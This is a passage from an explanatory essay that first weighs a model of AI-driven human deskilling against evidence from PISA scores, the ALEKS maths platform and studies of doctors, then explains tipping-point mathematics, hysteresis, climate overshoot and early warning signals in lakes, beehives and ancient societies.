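- 38 per cent after about 240 months, from airline pilots

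A curve with one adjustable speed can always pass through one point, so the four fits cannot show that the equation is right. The points are also doubtful. The Turkish pupils studied a different topic in each session and took a test after each one, so their 17 per cent was not a loss that built up over four sessions. The pilots' 38 per cent is the share who failed certain tasks, but the researchers treat it as the fall in average skill.

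Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in these scores. But the researchers use internet adoption in place of delegation, and a pupil with internet access may still do her own mathematics. They also treat adoption as an input instead of calculating it from the model, so they use only the first equation and do not test the feedback between skill and delegation that creates the threshold. The good fit may have little to do with technology. A rival model without technology, in which each country starts from its own level and all decline at the same rate, accounts for 96.1 per cent of the variation, though it has 16 fitted numbers and theirs has three.

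Park and colleagues accept that the threshold is a hypothesis until long-term studies test it, but their own estimates suggest that AI has already passed it. They estimate *K* by dividing an AI's scores on four professional and academic tests by those of human experts. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, which is just over the threshold, and 0.96 for a model from April 2025. They regard these values as upper limits, because tests may overstate what AI can do in real work. Even so, the speeds they fitted to the pupils and the doctors imply that continued use would halve a skill within about 15 sessions or 35 weeks, a loss large enough that it should be visible by now.

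### Since GPT-4

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for lost learning in the records of ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which the student has to solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27 per cent among college students and 31 per cent among high-school students. It did not change detectably among fifth-graders.

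In supervised college placement tests, students spent as long on word problems as before, but their odds of getting one right had fallen by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had an 80 per cent chance of a correct answer would now have a 75 per cent chance. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

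The researchers could not see whether students were using AI, as FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* points out. But few other causes would raise scores on unsupervised tests, lower them on supervised ones, and affect only problems that are easy to paste into an AI tool. The study is not randomised, but it is strong evidence that students have been using AI to do their practice and learning somewhat less as a result.

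The change has also been gradual. Rismanchian and colleagues found that the gap in study time widened from quarter to quarter, with no sign of the sudden collapse in the simulation. School scores show no sudden collapse either. According to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026), average mathematics scores in its member countries fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, or 3 points a year. They had fallen by 15 points between 2018 and 2022, or almost 4 points a year, although the pandemic probably made that earlier fall worse. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that reading scores fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, while science scores did not change. The fall in reading is large, but AI is only one of its possible causes.

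This does not refute the model. Most pupils delegate only part of their work, and a step in the simulation has no fixed length in weeks or years, so the collapse could always still be ahead. Without a fixed timescale, the model is also little help to a government deciding when to act.

### Practising without the tool

Park and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI as the remedy. They simulated a rule that reserves a fixed share of tasks for people, with an AI at 0.9.

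| Share of tasks done without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In the simulation, working without AI one working day in five nearly doubles the skill that people keep, but still leaves them with less than a third of full skill. To keep more than half, they have to work without it two days in five. Breakdowns have a similar effect because they force people to practise. Average skill is 0.127 when the AI never fails and 0.346 when it is unavailable a quarter of the time.

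People probably need a rule for when to practice a skill, because deciding each morning whether to skip one more session puts them in much the same position as Quinn's self-torturer, who accepts a series of increases in pain, each too small to notice, and ends up in agony.

Aviation offers a precedent, though it is a recommendation rather than a rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert on manual flying in 2013 and another later. Park and colleagues say the alerts recommend that airline pilots fly by hand more often during quiet phases of flight, but they give no figures on whether this has worked. They also report that pilots who used automation kept their hand skills well but lost more of their ability to keep track of the flight. If so, flying by hand practises the skill that needs less practice. The evidence is mixed, since one of the two studies they cite found,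 according to its title, that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills".

The Polish doctors' results give reason to doubt this remedy. After the AI arrived, they still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47 per cent) without it, which is far more practice than one day in five. Either the drop in their results was not a loss of skill, or that much practice did not prevent one. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, as saying that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

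For learners, there is better evidence for redesigning the tool than for limiting its use. GPT Tutor made pupils do part of the work themselves, and it is the only remedy described here that researchers have compared with an ordinary chatbot in a randomised experiment. It would be less useful to someone who just wants the job finished, because a tool that withholds the answer saves much less time.

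### Skills that nobody misses

People have been glad to give up many skills, such as taking shorthand and starting a car with a crank. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that pooled evidence from earlier technologies mostly contradicts the idea of lasting skill loss.

A person who gives up one skill has more time to improve another. Park and colleagues simulated this with two skills that compete for the same hours. When AI took over the first and people put all the time they saved into the second, their average skill rose slightly. The gain disappeared once AI could do both. The researchers think calculators are harmless because arithmetic is a tiny part of what people do with their minds, so they still have other skills to improve. They estimate that calculators cover 1 per cent of this mental work and that AI will cover 80 per cent in 2030, but both numbers are rough guesses.

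A lost skill matters more if somebody has to step in when the machine fails or notice when it is wrong. Bastani and colleagues make the second point about generative AI, whose users must check its output. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas unaided may also be slow to notice that the AI has missed one. In the Polish centres, doctors working with the AI found fewer adenomas than they once had alone. Patients would still be better off, despite the lost skill, if doctors and the AI together found more and the AI were available for every examination.

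One person can also do without a skill that another needs. An adult who has forgotten how to divide fractions can use a calculator and lose very little. But a child who has never learned will need fractions again for algebra, as Liu and colleagues point out, and she can't tell which of the exercises she skips will matter later.

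## How slow pressure produces sudden and lasting change

A shallow lake can stay clear for many years while taking in phosphorus from farms and sewage, then turn murky within a few summers and remain murky even after the phosphorus has fallen. Such a lake has two stable conditions, clear and murky, with a dividing point between them, as in the model of skill and delegation. A short equation can show how the lake moves from one to the other.

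### A lake in one equation

d*x*/d*t* = *r* + *x* − *x*³

The state of the lake is *x*, which is positive when the water is clear and negative when it is murky. The driver, *r*, measures how strongly outside conditions favour clear water, so adding phosphorus lowers *r*. The left side is the rate at which *x* changes. The water gets clearer when the right side is positive, gets murkier when it is negative, and stays the same when it is zero. The numbers have no units, and the equation leaves out nearly everything about a real lake except the feedback.

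The term *x* stands for that feedback. Clear water lets light reach the plants on the bottom, and the plants keep the water clear by taking up nutrients, holding the mud down, and sheltering the water fleas that eat algae (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001, *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*). Without plants, fish eat the water fleas and stir up mud while looking for food. Clear water therefore tends to get clearer and murky water murkier. The term −*x*³ limits both changes because it is tiny when *x* is near zero and large when it is far from zero.

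Suppose *r* is 0. At *x* = 1 the right side is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the lake rests there. If something lowers *x* to 0.9, the right side becomes 0.171, and the lake climbs back to 1. On the murky side, the lake returns to *x* = −1 after a small disturbance in the same way. The lake could also rest at *x* = 0, but only if nothing disturbed it. From 0.1 it moves up to 1, and from −0.1 it moves down to −1, so 0 is the dividing point between the two states.

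The table shows what happens to these three points as phosphorus slowly lowers *r*.

| *r* | Clear resting point | Dividing point | Murky resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | none | none |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | −1.09 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | −1.13 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | −1.15 |
| −0.5 | none | none | −1.19 |

As *r* falls from 0.5 to −0.38, the clarity *x* of an initially clear lake falls by only 0.56. Lowering *r* by another 0.01 then reduces clarity by 1.79, more than three times as much. This happens because the lake can rest only where *r* = *x*³ − *x*, and for positive *x* the right side is never below about −0.385, its value at *x* = 0.577. Once *r* is lower than this, no clear resting point exists, and *x* falls until it reaches the murky one. Mathematicians call such a threshold a fold because the curve of resting points bends back on itself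 there.

Raising *r* back to −0.38 doesn't make the water clear again, because the lake also has a murky resting point there, at −1.15. The lake stays murky until *r* reaches about +0.385, where the murky resting point disappears. For any *r* between −0.385 and +0.385, the lake can be clear or murky depending on its history, which is called hysteresis.

The width of that range depends on the strength of the feedback. If *b* × *x* replaces *x* in the equation, the thresholds are at ±√(4*b*³/27), a formula that *Modelling nonlinear dynamics of interacting tipping elements on complex networks* (2020) gives in a more general form. With *b* = 1 they are at ±0.385, and with *b* = 0.5 they are at ±0.136. If *b* is zero or negative, so that damping cancels or outweighs the feedback, there are no thresholds, and the lake gets murkier and clearer along the same path. According to Scheffer and colleagues,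 deeper lakes may respond smoothly in this way.

### Lake Veluwe

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which is 1.5 metres deep on average, lost its underwater plants and later regained them. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues report in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* that the plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only when it was below 0.10.

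In 1979 the lake's managers cut the inflow of phosphorus by about two thirds. The algae declined quickly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up the mud. In the 1990s commercial fishing reduced the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The plants spread, and from 1996, seventeen years after the phosphorus cut, the whole lake was clear.

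The record is unusually good, but nobody measured the plants in the early 1960s, so the researchers estimated them from counts of plant-eating birds. They also say that field data alone cannot formally prove cause and effect. For about ten years, the lake was clear above the plants and murky elsewhere, a mixed condition that the equation doesn't include.

Removing bream can also restore a lake without reversing the driver, because it changes the lake's state directly. In the equation, a murky lake at *r* = −0.3 becomes clear if *x* is raised from −1.13 to just above 0.34, even though *r* stays the same. Scheffer and colleagues report that temporarily removing most of the fish has permanently cleared whole lakes, provided the nutrient level was not too high.

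### Tipped by a shock

A shock can also push a clear lake into the other state before *r* reaches the threshold. At *r* = 0, a storm would have to lower *x* by 1 to carry the lake past the dividing point. At *r* = −0.3, a drop of 0.45 is enough, and at *r* = −0.38, a drop of 0.11. The lake would look much the same at *r* = −0.3 as at *r* = 0, but it would have lost more than half of its *resilience*, the largest disturbance it can absorb without changing to the other state.

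Something similar seems to have happened on Caribbean coral reefs. Fishing removed many of the fish that graze on algae, and sea urchins took over the grazing. A hurricane badly damaged the reefs in 1981, but the urchins kept the algae down and coral began to return. A disease then killed most of the urchins, and algae overgrew the reefs. The disease triggered the change, but it would probably have done much less harm if grazing fish had still been plentiful.

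In noise-induced tipping, a run of small disturbances has the same effect as one large one because enough of them happen to push the same way. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a system's two states as valleys with a barrier between them. When the disturbances are weak, the average time before the system crosses grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. By that rule, a system that would last 10,000 years on average lasts only about 100 if the barrier is half as high.

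Because of noise, no level of the driver is completely safe. A lower level only makes tipping less likely in any given year. But a system tipped by noise still has its old resting point, so a later shock or deliberate action may push it back.

### When speed alone decides

A driver can tip a system without reaching any dangerous level, just by changing too fast. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, called this rate-induced tipping and illustrated it with a second equation:

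d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *λ*)² − *μ*

The driver *λ* (lambda) rises at a constant speed *v*, and *μ* (mu) is a fixed positive number, say 1. If *λ* stood still, the system would rest at *x* = −*λ* − 1, with a dividing point 2 units above. This holds for every value of *λ*, so no level of the driver is dangerous in itself. But the resting point moves down by as much as *λ* rises, and *x* has to follow it.

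*x* can never fall faster than 1 unit per unit of time, because a square is never negative and so the right side of the equation is never below −1. If *v* is 0.75, the system settles half a unit behind its resting point, where *x* falls as fast as the resting point does, since (−0.5)² − 1 = −0.75. If *v* is 1.1, the system falls further behind until it crosses the dividing point, after which it moves away ever faster. In general, the system follows its resting point if *v* is below *μ* and escapes if *v* is above *μ*.

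Suppose *λ* has to rise by 20 in total. At a speed of 0.75, this takes about 27 units of time, and the system arrives safely. At a speed of 1.1, it would take about 18, but the system crosses the dividing point after 8. The two cases have the same starting point and destination and differ only in speed, so the comparison is a clear formal argument for preferring gradual change.

However, with *μ* = 1, *λ* can jump instantly by anything less than 2 without harm, because the jump doesn't carry the system past the dividing point. A system that has already had a shock tolerates less speed than one at rest. If it starts three quarters of the way from the resting point to the dividing point, the speed limit falls from 1 to 0.75. Slowing a change down protects a system only if a safe state still exists. In the lake equation, the clear state disappears at *r* = −0.385 however gradually *r* gets there,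 so a slower change only delays the collapse.

*Tipping phenomena and points of no return in ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) analyses an ecological model in which plant-eating animals thrive if plant growth speeds up gradually but die out if it speeds up too quickly. They die out because they can't keep the plants short, and tall or dense plants are harder to graze. Rabbits, for instance, avoid overgrown bushes for fear of predators.

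Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, give examples from other fields, such as peat soils that suddenly release their carbon if the air warms too quickly, and nerve cells that fire only when a voltage rises fast enough. A nerve cell returns to rest afterwards, so rate-induced tipping need not be permanent. They also warn that the critical speed can be much slower than the speed at which the system recovers from a disturbance, so a change that looks slow can still cause tipping. This happens when a small change in the driver moves the resting point a long way.

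### Crossing a threshold and coming back

In the lake equation, a lake that has just crossed the threshold collapses slowly at first. At *r* = −0.40 the lake can no longer settle in a clear-water state, but *x* is falling at a speed of only 0.015 when it passes 0.577. Later in the collapse, *x* falls about fifty times as fast. If *r* rises again during the slow part, the lake can recover.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied this to global warming. They used a rule that Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, had derived. An overshoot is safe if

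*χ* < 16 × *τ*² / *t*²

where *t* is the time spent beyond the threshold and *τ* (tau) is roughly how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance. The size of the overshoot, *χ* (chi), is a fraction of the distance between the threshold and the level at which the driver finally settles. Say the threshold is 4 °C of warming, the peak is 5 °C and the temperature finally settles at 1.5 °C. Then *χ* is 1/2.5, or 0.4, and the temperature must come back below 4 °C within about 6.3 times *τ*. For a system that recovers in 50 years this allows some 316 years, and for one that recovers in a single year, about six. Staying over the threshold twice as long cuts the permitted overshoot to a quarter.

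A larger overshoot can therefore be safer than a smaller one if it is shorter. Ritchie and colleagues simulated overshoots in a simple model of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north, where the threshold is 4 °C of warming. When warming exceeded the threshold by 1 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, the current collapsed to less than a quarter of its strength and stayed there. When warming exceeded the threshold by 2 °C but settled within 1,150 years, the current weakened sharply and then recovered.

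Two other scenarios had opposite outcomes. When warming peaked at 3.5 °C and took 350 years to settle, the model's ice cap disappeared, but the Amazon forest survived because warming never reached its threshold. When warming peaked at 5 °C and took 120 years to settle, the ice cap survived and the forest died back. The ice responds slowly, so its survival depends on how long the heat lasts. The forest responds so fast that almost any overshoot of its threshold causes dieback. Whether a short, sharp change is better than a long, mild one therefore depends on which system one wants to protect.

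For a slow system, the point of no return lies beyond the threshold, and how far beyond depends partly on how fast people can reduce the driver. Ritchie and colleagues note that existing technology may not be able to cool the planet as quickly as the safe scenarios require. They used deliberately simple models and treated each system alone, although a system that tips may push another closer to its threshold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) has since derived a similar rule for a slow system that acts on a fast one. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the original rule holds only for shallow overshoots and that the safe time shrinks faster for deeper ones.

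Reversing a change can itself be dangerous. Under some conditions in O'Keeffe and Wieczorek's model, the animals would have survived the original change, but reversing it wiped them out.

In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), the resilience researcher Steven Lade worried that people could misread the overshoot result as permission to do nothing for a century. Peter Cox, who co-wrote the overshoot study, concluded instead that it is always worth trying to slow and reverse the warming. The arithmetic supports Cox, because time over the threshold is squared in the calculation, so delay adds more to the risk than anything else. But delay is tempting because a slow system can look almost healthy long after it crosses the threshold.

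### How common thresholds are

All of this concerns systems that have thresholds, and it is hard to find out how many do. In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand of the University of Oldenburg and colleagues looked for thresholds in 36 reviews, which together held 4,601 measurements of how living communities respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. If thresholds were common, some communities under strong pressure should respond in a new way while others respond in the old way, so the results should spread out or split into two groups.

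| Pattern in the data | Reviews that showed it, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The response changed as the pressure grew | 23 |
| The spread of responses changed | 8 |
| The spread changed in a way that fits a threshold | 3 |
| The responses split into separate groups | 0 |

The three included warming on coral reefs. In most of the others, more pressure simply had more effect, with wide variation at every level.

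The result doesn't show that thresholds are rare. When Hillebrand's team tested their methods on invented data with built-in thresholds, moderate random variation was enough to hide them. Pooling data from many places can hide them too. If ten lakes turn murky at ten different phosphorus levels, from 0.11 to 0.20 milligrams per litre in steps of 0.01, each lake flips suddenly, but the share of clear lakes falls steadily, by a tenth at every step. A graph of all ten together shows no threshold.

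Studies of single places find sudden shifts more often. About 5,000 years ago, much of the Sahara quickly turned from grassland and lakes into desert, although the summer sunlight that drove the change had been weakening gradually for thousands of years. *Special feature*, a collection of studies of old sediments, reports several ecosystems that reorganised in response to outside pressure and presents them as a counterweight to Hillebrand's result. But researchers tend to pick places where something dramatic happened, and an ecosystem may reorganise without crossing a threshold.

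The theory is disputed even for shallow lakes, where it was developed. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, conclude that the idea of two stable states doesn't help explain long-term changes in the amount of algae in these lakes. The nine-lake study also found few critical transitions. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* attributes much of the wider dispute to ecologists working at different scales, some looking for patterns and others for mechanisms. That is probably right, and Lake Veluwe very likely had a threshold even if many other lakes have none.

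Based on his team's result, Hillebrand warns in idw's press release *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020) that those who wait for clear tipping points risk overlooking small changes that add up to a shifting baseline. The opposite mistake is to ignore partial evidence of a threshold because nobody has proved it. A manager who does this may cross the threshold and find the change hard to reverse because of hysteresis.

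### What a tipping point in a society would require

People now speak of tipping points in politics and markets as freely as in lakes. Hastings and colleagues describe the Arab Spring of 2010–2011 as a cascade of tipping points, in which mass protest spread between countries but skipped some. They also mention that food prices were rising across the region. Protest in one country may have set off protest in the next, which would be feedback, or the countries may simply have responded to the same price pressure at about the same time. Both explanations fit the sudden protests, so the suddenness alone doesn't show whether feedback was at work.

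Ecologists require more evidence than suddenness, as the first section described, and the same standard can apply to a city's trams. The first thing to measure is the strength of the feedback. Suppose the company cuts service by 10 per cent and this drives away 6 per cent of the riders, whose lost fares force a further cut of 6 per cent. That cut drives away another 3.6 per cent, and so on. The cuts get smaller each round and level off at a total of 25 per cent, so there is feedback but no tipping point. If each cut instead drove away more riders than the cut before it, the service would go on shrinking without any new pressure from cars. Evidence of a tipping point therefore has to show that each round is larger than the last, not only that cuts and lost riders lead to each other.

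Attributing the collapse of the trams to a gradual rise in car use also requires evidence that the pressure on them did not rise suddenly. If the council doubled fares the year before the collapse, the fares may explain it. If slow pressure was the cause, cities with similar car ownership should fall into two groups, those with good trams and those with hardly any, with few in between. Even if car use later fell to its old level, the trams should not recover without some further push.

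A system can show hysteresis for reasons other than a critical transition. A railway line that costs more to rebuild than to keep has hysteresis because of the price of laying track. Hysteresis is also hard to test for, even in lakes. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* could establish only some of the conditions for a critical transition in Lake Sanabria in Spain, because testing for hysteresis needed a longer record in which rainfall both rose and fell. The conditions that shape a country's history seldom reverse in a way that allows such a test. People can also see a collapse coming and change the rules partway through, as when a council votes to subsidize its trams, so an equation that held last year may not hold next year.

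If the skills that employers want change faster than people can retrain, workers fall behind, but this alone isn't rate-induced tipping. In Ashwin's equation, the pull back towards the resting point weakens once the system has fallen far enough behind. A claim that the same happens to workers would need evidence that those who are far behind also learn more slowly, for example because employers train only the staff they already have. Economists could measure this. If this turned out to be false, a slower pace of change would still spare people hardship but wouldn't prevent a collapse.

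Change without a threshold can also be harmful. The marshes that Odum described disappeared one tract at a time, and their loss can be explained without a tipping point. Suppose that draining a tract costs $10,000 and restoring it costs $100,000. Five hundred tracts then cost $5 million to drain and $50 million to restore. Draining the five-hundredth tract does no more damage than draining the first, so measurements of the marsh would not reveal a threshold at which the owners must stop.

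## Whether a coming threshold gives warning

A lake near its threshold can still look clear, but it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the lake equation, the recovery rate near a resting point is 3*x*² − 1, which falls from 2 to 0.19 as *r* falls from 0 to −0.38, just short of the threshold. Anyone who could measure this rate would therefore have a warning well before the water changed. Researchers look for *early warning signals*, statistical patterns in measurements that may show that a threshold is near.

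### Critical slowing down

Recovery slows because the pull back towards the resting point weakens as the system approaches the threshold, and vanishes there. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain that this "critical slowing down" occurs in any continuous model that approaches a fold, and usually starts far from it. Experiments with lasers and nerve cells have confirmed the effect. The most direct test is to give the system a small push and time its return. Researchers can't do this to a climate, but weather and chance events constantly disturb most systems, so they study the resulting fluctuations.

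Let *k* be the recovery rate and Δ*t* the time between two measurements. During that time, any deviation from normal shrinks to a fraction *a* of its size:

*a* = exp(−*k*Δ*t*)

This fraction is the *autocorrelation*, which shows how closely each measurement resembles the one before. It is near 0 if the system forgets a disturbance before the next measurement, and near 1 if it hardly recovers at all. Meanwhile new random shocks arrive, with variance σ². The variance *V* of the measurements, which shows how widely they swing, consists of what remains of the old deviations plus the new shocks, so *V* = *a*²*V* + σ². Solving for *V* gives

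*V* = σ² / (1 − *a*²)

The table sets σ² and Δ*t* to 1.

| Recovery rate *k* | Autocorrelation | Variance | Time until half of a disturbance has faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

The shocks are the same size in every row. They just take longer to fade, so more of them pile up.

Variance alone can mislead, because it also rises when the shocks get bigger. If storms became twice as strong while *k* stayed at 1, the variance would rise from 1.2 to 4.6, but the autocorrelation would stay at 0.37. Researchers therefore prefer to see variance and autocorrelation rise together. They also look for lopsided fluctuations, since a system spends more time on the side nearer the dividing point, and for "flickering", in which the system jumps briefly into the other state and back.

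### Signals before known shifts

*Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) examined eight abrupt climate shifts, from the end of the ice-free "greenhouse" Earth about 34 million years ago to the drying of the Sahara. Autocorrelation rose in the data leading up to all eight shifts. Comparison with randomised records showed that about half of these rises, including the Sahara's, could well have been chance when taken individually, but the probability of all eight occurring by chance was about 0.3 per cent. The three clearest trends came from the three most detailed records.

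In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) deliberately caused a regime shift in a lake. The lake was full of small fish that eat zooplankton, and the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat the small fish. There were 39 adult bass at the start of 2008. The researchers added 42 more in three batches, and in 2009 the bass produced more than a thousand young. For comparison, the team also studied a nearby lake that bass already dominated. They tracked chlorophyll in both lakes as a measure of how much algae the water held.

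In the summer of 2009, the stocked lake at times showed far more variation in chlorophyll than its neighbour, and the autocorrelation of its chlorophyll came close to 1. By about mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton. The warning signals therefore appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

The food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared, so this was not quite a year's notice. The experiment did not test whether anyone could still have stopped the change at that point. Carpenter and colleagues call their conditions ideal because the driver changed slowly, they measured often, and they had an undisturbed lake for comparison. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter concedes that such intense monitoring may not be practical for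 every threatened ecosystem.

Even a clear signal does not show when a threshold will be crossed. Marten Scheffer, the Dutch ecologist who co-wrote the climate study, said in *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point* (2008) that comparable signals may appear hours before an epileptic seizure. He said the signals in the climate records show that the system is heading for a critical point, but that it is hard to tell how close that point is.

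### The records that did not tip

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviews two decades of attempts to detect early warning signals in real data and finds that most published cases reported success. But researchers have mostly tested the signals on systems they already knew had changed, and such tests can't show how often the same signals appear when no change follows.

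The nine-lake study by O’Brien and colleagues, which found few true critical transitions, deliberately included lakes that had not changed. It used 44 records of single kinds of plankton from communities that later went through a critical transition and 242 from communities that did not. The researchers prepared the data in whatever way gave each warning method its best results on the first group, yet most indicators did no better than chance. The classic method, which follows one record through a sliding window of time, was right only 29 per cent of the time with yearly data. The best method, which combined several records, was right 59 per cent of the time with monthly data and 71 per cent with yearly data, but the margins of error included 50 per cent.

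The study also tested EWSNet, a machine-learning program that estimates the probability of a transition. In one setting, EWSNet flagged 92 per cent of the monthly records that were heading for a transition, but also 80 per cent of those that were not. A test on the first group alone would have missed these false alarms. At these rates, the program would give about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones, so only 17 per cent of its alarms would be right. Since 15 per cent of all the records were heading for a transition anyway, a lake's manager would learn almost nothing from an alarm.

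Two other habits make warning signals look more reliable in the published record than they are. Jäger and Füllsack (2019) point out in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* that studies that find no signal seldom get published. A researcher who knows when a system collapsed can also try different measurements, filters and alarm levels until one gives a warning at the right time. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* that indicators chosen this way may fail on future shifts.

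### Ten beehives

A warning signal can fail for different reasons. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, propose three tests: whether the system could tip in a way that would slow it down first, whether the slowing can be measured with the data available, and whether the measurement predicts which systems will collapse. They applied all three to honeybee colonies, which can die within one or two years of an infestation by *Varroa* mites.

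Three models of a honeybee colony passed the first test. In these models, the number of bees falls smoothly to zero as the death rate of foraging bees rises to a critical value. Recovery slows on the way, even though there is no sudden drop like the one in the lake equation.

They did badly on the second. In simulations with one year of data, no lasting signal appeared, however often the researchers sampled. With frequent sampling, signals became detectable after about 1,600 days. That is more than four years, at least twice as long as the mites could take to kill the colony.

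For the third test, the researchers used temperatures recorded in ten real hives in northern Italy in 2018. All five colonies that beekeepers had treated against mites survived, while four of the five untreated colonies collapsed. Bees keep a healthy hive at about 35 °C in summer, so temperature might show how a colony is doing. The table shows how well each measure separated the collapsing colonies from the survivors, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

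| Measure | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they rose in healthy hives too. These signals were unreliable partly because temperature is a poor guide to the number of bees. In some hives, it stayed steady for weeks while the colony shrank. With only ten hives, the exact scores mean little, but the best measure was also the simplest, a fall in average temperature, which requires no theory of thresholds. Proverbio and colleagues add that even an unreliable alert could be useful if it came a month early and the beekeeper could act on it.

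### Late warnings and none

Slowing down gives warning only if the system approaches its threshold gradually. A large, sudden shock can tip a system that has shown no sign of weakening. Researchers disagree about rate-induced tipping, in which the driver changes too fast for the system to follow. Dakos and colleagues say in a 2024 review that it could give warning, while Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, list it among the kinds of tipping that may not. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also describe models in which a system recovers faster as it nears a transition, so that variance and autocorrelation fall. The usual signals can also precede a smooth change that does no great harm.

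Measuring the wrong thing can also hide a signal. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analyse a measurement that mixes the part of a system that is about to tip with a part that isn't. Suppose a tenth of the variance initially comes from the part about to tip. In their equations, that contribution doubles by the time the driver has covered three quarters of the distance to the threshold, but the total variance rises by only a tenth. Few people would notice such a small rise in real data. Anyone who took the measurement at face value would also think the threshold was further away than it was.

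The warning can be very short when one system tips another. Ashwin and colleagues call it an accelerating cascade when a slow driver acts on a slow system, which in turn acts on a faster one. Suppose the groundwater under a farming region sinks for sixty years. When the wells finally run dry, most of the farms fail within three years, and the local bank, which has lent to them all, collapses in a week. For sixty years the bank's accounts show no loss of stability, because its driver, the share of farmers who can't repay, has barely moved. The accounts can give warning only during the three years when the farms are failing. The region's water and farm records might have given an earlier warning, but only to someone who knew that the bank depended on the farms and their water.

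Predictions also go wrong when the driver changes direction. In one of Ashwin and colleagues' simulations, the driver came close to the threshold and then turned back. The system was losing stability, but a forecast that extended the trend predicted a shift that never came. If a society heeded a warning and changed course, its records would show the same pattern, and people might later call the warning a false alarm. Even when the driver moved steadily in one direction, forecasts became much less accurate the further ahead they extended.

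### Ancient societies

Archaeologists have tried these methods on human societies, where the outcome is known and some records cover centuries. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses tree rings to count the trees that people in the south-western United States felled for building each year between about AD 500 and 1300. It identifies five transformations, most of which ended a distinct period of architecture, pottery and settlement.

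Autocorrelation in tree-felling rose in the decades before four of the five transformations. Randomised records would produce such a set of trends about 0.4 per cent of the time. Poor harvests alone don't explain the transformations, because some earlier and more severe downturns in maize-growing conditions led to no collapse. The researchers suggest that as problems such as violence grew, people became less attached to the old way of life, and unrest after a bad year took longer to die down.

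The exception was the most famous case, in the late 1200s, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region. The signals before it were erratic. The record for that period is short, so noise may have hidden a warning, or this collapse may have been of a different kind. The researchers had also split the last period in two at a sharp drop in building in 1217, and one of their four successes depends on that choice.

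IFLScience's *Warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations* reports on a similar study of Neolithic Europe by the anthropologist Sean Downey. Downey analyzed more than 13,000 dated items from over 2,000 sites in nine regions and found warning signals before at least seven population collapses.

These results are encouraging, since tree-felling and settlement remains are very indirect measures of a society's stability. But the Pueblo study has the same weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in ecology. Every period in it ended in a transformation, so it can't show how often tree-felling would have given the same signal in a society that carried on as before.

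### Trams and other modern records

The three tests are harder to pass for a technology than for a beehive. The first requires evidence that the system has a threshold, and nobody has that evidence for most social changes. Models offer a little support. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals* (2023) describes comparisons, including one for a fishery, in which adding people's behaviour to an ecological model always created more tipping points.

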